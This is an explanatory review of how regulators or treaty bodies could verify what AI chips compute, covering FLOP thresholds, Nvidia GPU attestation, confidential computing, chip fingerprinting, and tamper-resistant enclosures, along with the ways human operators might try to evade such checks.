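# Verifying What AI Chips Do: On-Chip Mechanisms, External Sensors and Remote Sensing

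## What must be verified, and against whom

Verification of AI computing means that an outside party, the verifier, checks an operator's claims about how many AI chips it has, where they are and what they run. These claims are the operator's declaration. The verifier could be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival government. The operator is whoever owns or runs the chips, and may have something to hide. Existing law mostly requires only a declaration. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking the computing figures that companies report.

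### The hardware and the rules

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions in parallel, the operations that make up nearly all of a neural network's work. Researchers usually count AI chips in "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes AI chips from gaming cards by how fast they can pass data to neighbouring chips. A cluster is a set of AI chips that work together on a job, and a data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, with their power supply and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also counts chips scattered over many sites as one cluster if a single organisation controls them.

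A model is a file of numbers called weights, and training changes them. For each piece of text, training runs a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and then a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Inference uses the finished model to produce output and needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per piece of text as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this extra arithmetic as a physical constraint on cheating, because an operator can spread the extra energy use over time but cannot update the weights without it. Training a large model also needs fast links between chips, because the weights do not fit on one chip and all the chips must stay synchronized. Inference can use much slower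 links. But the same chips are used for training, inference and climate models, so counting them does not show what they are doing.

Ansari gives the usual three reasons for regulating computing rather than models. Large training runs draw a lot of power in identifiable places, a government can deny someone chips, and arithmetic operations are countable. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them. The supply chain also makes chips easier to regulate. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a handful of companies design the chips, make them and build the machines for making them, and that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules on these chips would therefore affect few people who use other kinds.

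The unit in these rules is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Treaty proposals would ban training above thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, depending on the proposal.

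A FLOP count is a crude measure of danger, and Ansari collects the objections to using it. The EU threshold is fixed, while the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months. Developers can stay under the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or get better answers from an old model by letting it compute for longer at inference. These objections concern where the threshold is set, and a verifier could address them by lowering it, but that makes checking harder, as the arithmetic below shows.

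### Three questions for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight treaty proposals and divided the task of verification into three questions:

- Do the declared chips do only what the operator declared?
- Do all newly made chips enter the declared stock?
- Do undeclared chips exist somewhere else?

An operator can cheat on declared chips in two ways. It can lie about a job, for example by calling a training run "inference", or it can describe every listed job truthfully and run an unlisted one on the same chips. Baker and colleagues treat these as different problems. The two need different evidence, because repeating a declared job can expose a lie about that job but cannot reveal a job missing from the list.

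New chips are in principle the easiest to track because few factories make them. If tracking worked perfectly from some date on, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, among those sold before that date. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to fail first as thresholds are lowered, since a site below about 10,000 H100-equivalents starts to look like any other commercial building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar argument for putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings, because better methods of distributed training let several modest sites work as one.

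An operator needs only one gap in verification to cheat. Perfect monitoring of declared chips achieves little if the operator has another 20,000 hidden in a warehouse. The operator can also combine some unexplained hours on declared chips with some hidden hardware.

### How much computing a check must account for

Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its rated speed. A training run at the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP would then take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 29 days.

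The significance of 7 million hidden chip-hours depends on how many chips the actor hiding them has. O'Gara and colleagues say typical frontier training uses more than 100,000 H100s. Running 100,000 chips for a year supplies 876 million chip-hours, and 7 million is about 0.8% of that.

| Size of training run | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 H100s | Share of one year's hours on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
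| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | 3 days | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 29 days | 0.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 289 days | 8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 694 million | 7.9 years | 79% |

So a verifier who cannot account for 1% of such an operator's chip time has not ruled out a run above the EU threshold. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same verifier could leave much more chip time unexplained. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, an approach known as compute accounting. Baker and colleagues, who limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

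The estimate also depends on the chips running at 40% of their rated speed. Shavit conservatively assumes full rated speed, at which the same run takes only 2.8 million chip-hours. An operator that runs honest work more efficiently than it admits can declare the slower figure and use the spare chip-hours for something else.

### Who might cheat

The weakest opponent is a cloud customer, who rents chips and controls only the software that runs on them. The customer can pad a training run with idle time, mix it with inference, or split it among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is split into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP each. The customer cannot alter the host's operating system or the hardware, so the cloud company can trust its own measurements.

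That assurance does not hold against an owner with physical access. The owner controls all the software on the machine, including the program that reads the chip's activity counters, and can return invented numbers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies this as the counters' main weakness and proposes using a current probe that belongs to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari likewise limit their claims about hardware owners to cases where something in the hardware stops the owner from altering the readings or feeding in false ones. The owner can also open the case, disturb the chip's voltage at a chosen moment to make a security check fail, or try to extract the secret key with which the chip signs its reports. Anyone with that key can pass off another device as the chip. Chip security has historically protected users from outsiders, but O'Gara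 and colleagues note that here the user may be the attacker, which is a different design problem.

A state can do everything a chip's owner can, and it has better laboratories. It can edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, though Ansari thinks it implausible that anyone would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor that a state inserts during design, packaging or manufacturing is a greater worry, because every chip in the production run then carries it. A government can also order several companies to contribute a small share of their chips to one secret run, so that no company looks very suspicious. Scher and Thiergart take states as their main opponent and ask how the United States and China could check each other. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, trusts neither the host computer nor the chip, and looks for timing and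 memory measurements that remain informative anyway.

Opponents differ in how much they mind getting caught, as well as in their resources. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", one who breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A seal that shows traces of tampering deters that opponent, even if a good laboratory can break it. An operator who no longer cares about discovery will break the seal, and the verifier will learn only that the agreement is over. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for treaties, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. That seems right for states that value the agreement, but other states would have to be deterred by other means.

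### Misses and false alarms

Any check can miss a violation (a missed detection) or flag innocent work (a false alarm). Judging a check requires both error rates, because a detector that flags everything would have no missed detections but would also flag all innocent work.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier sorts chip activity into training and everything else. In their baseline test, it missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If an operator declared that 10,000 chips were doing inference, but 10 were secretly training, one pass of the classifier would probably catch all 10. It would also flag about 306 chips that were not training, so only about one flag in 32 would be correct. Repeating the measurement helps if the errors are random, but not if a legitimate program looks like training every time.

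The verifier can adjust the threshold at which the classifier raises a flag to get fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to accept more misses to avoid harassing paying customers. False alarms do even more harm when a device responds to them automatically. O'Gara and colleagues note that if protective enclosures respond to tampering, even a small rate of false alerts could interfere with training across thousands of chips. If each enclosure misfired once in ten years, a cluster with 10,000 of them would have nearly three misfires a day.

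Both rates also depend on the adversary. A miss rate measured on ordinary training runs is weak evidence of how often a verifier would miss runs that someone has disguised.

### What the operator needs to keep secret

Even an honest operator has good reasons to resist inspection. A rival who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The training code and its settings are trade secrets, the training data may be confidential, and a record of inference contains whatever users typed. Baker and colleagues note that past arms control depended on verification methods that did not leak sensitive information. They consider a list of chips and sites much less sensitive than a record of what the chips ran, which would contain a company's core intellectual property.

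This limits the evidence available. If a verifier measures only physical quantities such as power and temperature, it learns little about the model, but it also cannot tell whether the training data included, say, forbidden biological sequences. It can instead have a program examine the weights and data inside a secured computer that releases only a short verdict, but then both sides must trust that computer. Ansari regards perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension. The verifier also has secrets to protect, because an operator who knows the exact test can prepare for it.

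### Shavit's scheme of 2023

Much of the later work builds on Shavit's March 2023 proposal, a three-step method for using the chips themselves to verify compliance with rules on training.

To create a log on the chip, its built-in software (firmware) briefly pauses the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The operator keeps the copy. The chip keeps or sends off only a hash, a short fingerprint that matches this copy and in practice no other. The timing must be random because otherwise the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

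Inspectors pick a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes of model weights. For each hash, the operator must provide a record of the training run that led to those weights. The verifier then tests the record using a procedure that keeps the data confidential.

Random inspection works only if the list of chips is complete, so chip-producing countries track each chip from the factory onwards.

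The number of inspections follows from elementary probability. Suppose a forbidden run uses $n$ of the operator's $C$ chips for $T$ days and each chip logs $f$ snapshots a day on average. One randomly chosen chip then holds incriminating evidence with probability

$$q = \frac{n}{C}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)$$

and to catch the run with probability $p$, inspectors need at least

$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

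chips. In the example above, a 30-day run needs about 9,650 of the operator's 100,000 H100s. With one snapshot every ten days, $q$ is about 9%, and 24 inspections give a 90% chance of a catch. On Shavit's assumption of full rated speed the run needs fewer chips and the number rises to 62. A snapshot proves a violation only if the run had already passed the limit when the chip took it, so Shavit's guarantee covers runs of at least twice the limit. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated 232,000 inspections a year to find runs of about 10^25 FLOP. That is work for some 232 inspectors, and the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

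Shavit presented this as a list of problems to solve, not a finished design, and some of the gaps are large. Firmware could not reliably tell training from other heavy computing, so he would have exempted some chips from logging. The guarantee would then have covered only the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, copies of it can spread undetected. Chipmakers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and the scheme cannot cover any training run small enough to fit on those chips.

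## Signed reports from the chip

Shavit's logging scheme works only if the verifier knows that a chip is running the logging firmware. A serial number on the case does not show this, and the operator can make its software report anything. The usual solution is attestation, in which the chip reports its identity and firmware and signs the report with a secret key that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia already sells data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) with this function, which it built for cloud customers who want assurance that the cloud company cannot read their data.

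### How attestation works

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. Only the holder of the secret key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

Nvidia has not published a full specification of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the drivers and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. With a fresh challenge from the verifier added, the process goes roughly like this:

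1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Only a small security processor on the chip can read the secret.
2. When the chip starts, it runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece helps check what follows. This is secure boot, and firmware without a valid signature does not load.
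3. The chip computes hashes of the firmware, called measurements. It mixes some of them with the fused secret to derive another key, the attestation key.
4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce. Without it, the operator could save a good report and send it again next year.
5. The chip returns a report and signs it with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
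6. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of correct values, and a single mismatch fails the chip.

A valid reply shows that something holding this chip's key loaded this firmware and answered after the verifier sent the nonce, but not what the chip computes afterwards. Two GPUs with the same firmware and settings would return the same hashes even if one was folding proteins and the other was part of a forbidden training run. The reply also gives the verifier no information about chips that never answer.

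The reply also goes out of date quickly. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at start-up. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. But an operator can reset its own machine, so it could pass the check, restart the chip in its ordinary mode and run something else. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without the approved firmware, or surprise queries that the chip must answer quickly. Surprise queries may be impossible in a cluster with no connection to outside networks.

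### Whose word the verifier is taking

Nvidia signs the firmware and the certificates, runs the revocation server and publishes the list of correct hashes. An American regulator might accept that, but China would have to rely on an American company to vouch for American chips. The United States would have the same problem with chips from Huawei.

A dishonest chip designer could sign new firmware at any time, or build in start-up code that reports a false hash of itself. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the designer's signing authority and giving it to the verifier. Both sides could work out the correct hashes together by emulating an honest start-up. Inspectors could also take a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, to check the circuits against the design. This is much more work than checking a signature, and the designer would have to disclose a lot.

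Nvidia says its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, but it added the on-chip root of trust (the fixed starting point for all these checks) and measured start-up only with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The older A100 therefore cannot give the same evidence. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the H20 and H800, versions Nvidia made for the Chinese market, among the supported chips. The newer Blackwell generation uses the same process for a single GPU.

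### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses attestation to keep a machine's owner from accessing the work running on it. The work runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is a computer defined in software. The host processor, the ordinary processor that hands work to the GPUs, encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU by encrypting everything that passes between the host processor and the GPU.

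Data inside the GPU are unencrypted because the GPU has to compute with them, so a firewall keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 from the host. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia does not document most of these registers, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposure mattered.

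The protection is also fairly new for groups of chips. Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs. Blackwell does, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 will protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs, far fewer than the 100,000 chips a training run can use.

A GPU cannot provide any of this without a host processor that has Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and can fully configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies.

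Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the link to the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the content of the driver's commands but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. A hostile host could alter this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers could not determine whether the path for ordinary GPU programs was secure, because the software is closed-source. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

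Confidential computing, used as Nvidia intended, could make verification harder. It protects a tenant from the owner of the machine, but under a treaty the operator may be both tenant and owner, and the feature would then hide the operator's work from the verifier. In full confidential mode, Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters and limits the server's management controller to basic readings of the card's health. Some methods for telling training from inference need the kind of data this mode withholds.

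The verifier therefore needs an agreed program inside the protected machine. The host processor signs a measurement of the software it loads at launch, so the verifier can check that the program is there. The program could put the verifier's secret test questions to the operator's model. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

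### What the protection costs in speed

The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but their method is sensible. They ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs and changed only whether the protection was on.

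| Work on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The difference between tuned and standard software comes from how the host submits work to the GPU. Submitting each task takes about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Generating one step of text can take about 180 small tasks, so the delays add up. In a synthetic test, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the host submitted every task separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them all as one bundle. Standard software can also leave the GPU idle while results travel back over the encrypted link, which caused the 34–39% loss in the table. *Benchmarking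 Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study of Hopper GPUs that also found transfers between host and GPU to be an important source of overhead.

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal speed for inference. Its own table for the newer B300 shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and text length. Twelve of the 14 fall short of 98%, but the average loss is still small, at 3.9%.

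The last row of the table matters more to a verifier looking for forbidden training. The chips in a training run constantly exchange updates, and encrypting this traffic slows it down however well the host bundles its tasks. On 100,000 chips, a loss of 10–13% is like switching off 10,000 to 13,000 of them. This estimate extrapolates from eight GPUs in one server, since Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also left out the time that attestation and start-up take.

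### Certificates for the work itself

Baker and colleagues want chips to sign statements about the work they do as well as the firmware they run. A hardware-backed workload certificate might state that particular weights came from particular code and training data, or that a particular model produced a piece of text. The design depends on secure boot on both the GPUs and the host processors. If the verifier knows that all of them run agreed system software, it can rely on that software to keep the records. Confidential computing helps but isn't essential. Open-source code for a limited version already exists, but the full design is an outline.

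When the operator loads a job, it attaches a declaration in a fixed format. The declaration states whether the job is training or inference and identifies the memory locations or data packets that will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The operator does not declare the code separately, because loading the code reveals it to the system software.

The system software then has to check the declaration, which is the hard part. It has to examine what happens inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves, because an operator could generate training data inside or disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, which should involve the real weights.

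The system software could run these checks itself. The verifier could also run them under confidential computing, which would keep the tests secret from the operator. Or the software could sign a log of the data for the verifier to examine later on a trusted cluster. The same options work for testing whether a model meets a safety rule.

Even perfect certificates are of little use if the operator can delete the ones it doesn't like. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip store a count of its certificates that can only go up, for instance by burning one more fuse for each certificate. If the chip signs a count of 412 and the operator hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. The chip signs the count together with a fresh nonce, so the operator can't pass off an old count as the current one.

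Alternatively, each certificate could state how many chip-hours the job used, and the verifier could add these up for compute accounting. This requires an accurate count of the chips and some assurance that they ran nearly all the time.

The log can still fail if the operator builds a cluster from both compliant and non-compliant chips. The non-compliant chips can exchange data without recording it, and a doctored host processor can send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU. If 900 chips in a cluster of 1,000 keep proper records, the verifier could read all 900 sets of certificates, find every signature valid, and still not know what the whole cluster was doing.

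Baker and colleagues propose that each compliant chip demand a certificate, signed by the verifier, from the other chips in its cluster. The main host processor could also list every chip in the cluster on the certificates, but that works only if the verifier can trust that processor. An operator might also swap a chip after the check. Encrypted links between the chips, repeated challenges or tamper-evident cameras would help guard against this.

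If all this worked, it would show more of what chips do than any outside sensor could. But Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough, though they leave open the possibility that existing ones are. Chipmakers design for speed first and rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products. System software is also a problem. Researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux in recent years, although a system built only for verification could be much smaller. Unlike software flaws, flaws in the circuits usually can't be patched, and fixing one might mean replacing millions of chips.

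### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Attestation and workload certificates both fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key. An alternative is to identify the chip by small manufacturing differences, which nobody can copy as a file. Tee and Happel tested this on Nvidia's H200 in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026).

A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes them repeatedly race to read and increase a shared counter. The number each processor reads shows its place in the order, and the pattern over many rounds differs from chip to chip. Tee and Happel developed the program largely by trial and error because the details of the chip's design are secret.

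The verifier also sends a seed, a number that determines which threads (streams of instructions) race and how long each one waits. The same chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed, so the operator cannot resend an old one. Before sale, someone runs the program on each chip with many seeds and stores the fingerprints. Later, the verifier picks one of those seeds that it has not yet used and compares the chip's fingerprint with the stored one.

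Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and 100% of the time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%) when they took the better match of two runs.

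This is a good result for a first test, but 24 chips is very few. The interval still allows an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrong identifications among 100,000 chips, and a larger set of chips would also contain more near-matches. The accuracy test was also easier than a verifier's task, because the method always chose the closest of the 24 registered chips. The test therefore did not measure how often the method would reject an unregistered H200 that an operator had swapped in for a registered one. The distances between fingerprints suggest that a cut-off could identify such swaps, although runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot.

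Registering a chip for five years of daily challenges also takes about 12 hours if the verifier stores eight runs for every seed. The stored answers must stay secret, because an operator who stole them could reply without the chip. MIT (2026) reports a way to manufacture chips that avoids storing such secrets outside the chip, but it cannot help with chips already in use.

Tee and Happel also don't know whether the fingerprint survives years of use, transport or changes in temperature. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports some encouraging evidence from a different, timing-based fingerprint, which barely changed while a Blackwell GPU was under heavy load. That study compared two different products, so it does not show that the method can separate chips of the same model. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA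 L40* (2026) separated two L40 GPUs with 100% accuracy by measuring how long each of their internal processors took to reach memory. The average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the processors differed clearly. The two cards ran different driver versions, which a larger study should rule out as a cause.

The biggest unknown is whether an operator could imitate a chip by collecting thousands of answers from a real H200 and building a model that predicts the rest. Tee and Happel say that ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the system, ideally with Nvidia's help. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an operator who has learned to fake one can be tested with another.

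Some fingerprints identify only the type of chip. Saleh K. uses tiny rounding differences in arithmetic to tell one GPU model from another. This would expose an operator who passed a challenge to a different GPU model, but not one who passed it to an identical GPU. The research group UnemploymentLabs looked for traces in published AI model weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a GPU generates them depends on how many internal processors it has. Hopper chips have 132, and the Blackwell chips in question have 148 or 152. The group matched the weights of several Chinese AI models to Blackwell, but could not say where the chips were or whether anyone had broken export rules. The pattern shows only which hardware produced the starting weights, so an operator who knew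 about the test could create those on a permitted chip and train the model on others.

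## Protecting chips and sensors against tampering

Signed reports and certificates are only as trustworthy as the machine that produces them, and the operator has that machine in its own building. The operator can study the hardware for years, buy laboratory equipment and practise on thousands of identical chips. An operator with 100,000 chips could ruin 100 of them (0.1% of its stock) while perfecting an attack and write them off as ordinary failures.

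The tools for tampering with chips are getting cheaper too. O'Gara and colleagues mention scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. Chipmakers use similar methods to find faults in their products.

The difficulty of tampering depends largely on whether the operator has to repeat the attack on every chip. Editing circuits one chip at a time is slow, but a flaw found by taking one chip apart may be exploitable on all the others. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect a company to confine any cheating to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. But they note that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped make the technical changes that let its cars cheat emissions tests.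 A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the work in secret, or thousands once it no longer minded getting caught.

The verifier can make tampering visible (tamper-evident protection) or make the hardware react to it (tamper-responsive protection). Petrie and Aarne think visible traces are enough for checking what chips have already done. Preventing future violations requires hardware that reacts to tampering.

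### Seals, cameras and inspections

A tamper-evident seal is a closure that should be impossible to open and restore without leaving a mark. Inspectors fit seals over the joints of a case, record what they look like, and compare them with that record on later visits. Cameras monitor the case between visits. Inspectors of nuclear materials already use both, and most data centres have cameras, so Petrie and Aarne expect both methods to be fairly simple to adapt. They estimate 2 to 10 person-years of work for a design that operators could deploy within one to three years.

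Seals have a mixed record in nuclear verification. Petrie and Aarne cite research that reportedly found ways to defeat some Cold War seals. They argue this matters less in a data centre, where an operator would have to defeat seals on a large share of the machines without anyone noticing.

Random inspections could detect tampering even if inspectors missed most forced seals. In the earlier example, a 30-day run at the EU threshold needed about 9,650 of 100,000 H100s, or roughly 1,200 of 12,500 eight-chip servers. Suppose the operator had to open all 1,200 to hide the run. If inspectors recognised every forced seal, they would need to check 23 random servers for a 90% chance of finding one. If they recognised only one in five, they would need to check about 120, which is still manageable.

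But this assumes that inspectors miss forced seals at random. If the operator can force a seal without leaving a trace that inspectors can detect, checking every server won't help. Petrie and Aarne therefore want outside experts to try to break any proposed seal before anyone relies on it, and suggest layering several kinds of protection.

Maintenance is a harder problem for AI servers than for stored nuclear material. A container of plutonium can stay shut for years, but technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts, and someone could disguise tampering as a repair. The verifier would need rules on who may open a server and how.

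Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict regime in which inspectors at first have continuing physical access to the chips and tamper-proof cameras monitor the work constantly. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes protecting the whole data centre with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and with verifiable control over who enters.

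Each camera is also in the operator's building, so it needs a protected key to sign its pictures. Without one, the operator could play back yesterday's recording. The verifier's other sensors need protection too, since the operator could move a current probe to a different cable or feed it a false signal.

### Enclosures that react

A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors to detect break-ins and a circuit that responds to them. In a common design, a thin conductor runs back and forth through the walls. Drilling through it changes its electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge), and the circuit measures both. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, sudden voltage changes and unusual temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors and circuit running when the power is off, since otherwise an attacker could unplug the machine first.

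Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect. A hole or a foreign object changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne point out that tests of one prototype had used only metallic probes, so its ability to detect other materials is unproven.

The mildest response to tampering is to erase the chip's secret keys, as some commercial security devices already do. The chip may still compute, but it can no longer sign reports under its own identity. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

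Erasing keys is not enough if the operator no longer cares about valid reports. To stop further use, the response has to disable the chip:

- Capacitors can send a damaging voltage through it. This needs only simple additional circuits, so it could suit existing chips.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, can scramble settings that the chip needs to work. The chipmaker has to design them in.
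- A thin layer of reactive material can burn out critical parts. This is the most experimental option.

A speaker at the 2025 security conference BSides Las Vegas presented research on destroying a GPU with commercially available products, so there is at least some practical work on the problem.

False alarms are very expensive when the response to tampering is permanent, because each one destroys working chips. Anyone who could trigger the response remotely could wreck a data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing remote triggering by keeping the tamper circuit entirely separate from the processor that communicates with the outside.

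### Enclosures that generate their own key

Tee and Happel identified GPUs by small manufacturing differences. An enclosure can similarly derive a secret key from its own irregularities. Components that do this are called physically unclonable functions (PUFs).

A manufacturer can protect a machine against tampering without a battery by embedding a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties. When the machine starts, a circuit measures the mesh and computes a key from the result. The machine does not need to store the key while it is off, so an attacker cannot read it then. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements change and the circuit computes the wrong key. The machine then cannot decrypt its data or sign valid reports.

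Petrie and Aarne describe several weaknesses. Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. The key also passes through wires and temporary storage when the machine uses it, and a fine enough probe might read it there. A PUF that generates many keys avoids reusing any one of them, but this doesn't help with stored data, which the machine must decrypt with the same key each time. It may be better to place the wires where nobody can reach them without damaging the mesh.

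The key must also protect something that the chip cannot run without. Firmware is an obvious candidate, but if many chips use the same firmware, a single employee of the chipmaker could unlock them all by leaking one unencrypted copy.

### Chip, board, server or rack

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small devices that use little power, whereas Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If an enclosure surrounds only the chip, its wall can pass between the chip and the cooling plate, but that part of the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure also contains the cooling plate, the heat has to leave through the wall some other way.

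An air-cooled enclosure needs openings in its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling as an unsolved problem for AI enclosures, along with getting fast data links through the wall.

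The need for repairs favours small enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If all 466 were unexpected, there would be about 0.15 hardware faults per chip per year. The rough rates below are based on that figure.

| What the enclosure contains | Hardware faults a year | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
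|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0.15 | An attacker needs very precise tools | Heat must cross a very thin wall |
| A board with two chips | 0.3 | A fault puts few chips out of use | The design must fit each type of board |
| A server with eight chips | 1.2 | It can keep standard outer dimensions | Air or liquid must cross the wall |
| A rack with 72 chips | 11 | Quickest to design and deploy | One break-in exposes all 72 chips |

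Some of these faults would clear without anyone opening the enclosure. But a sealed rack with two or three spare chips might not last a year at this fault rate. Spares are also easier to use in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

Small enclosures need more encryption because more of the traffic passes outside the protected area. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11%, so it is better to put the memory inside the enclosure. These estimates cover only the arithmetic. The 10–13% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured in training suggests that the actual overhead is higher.

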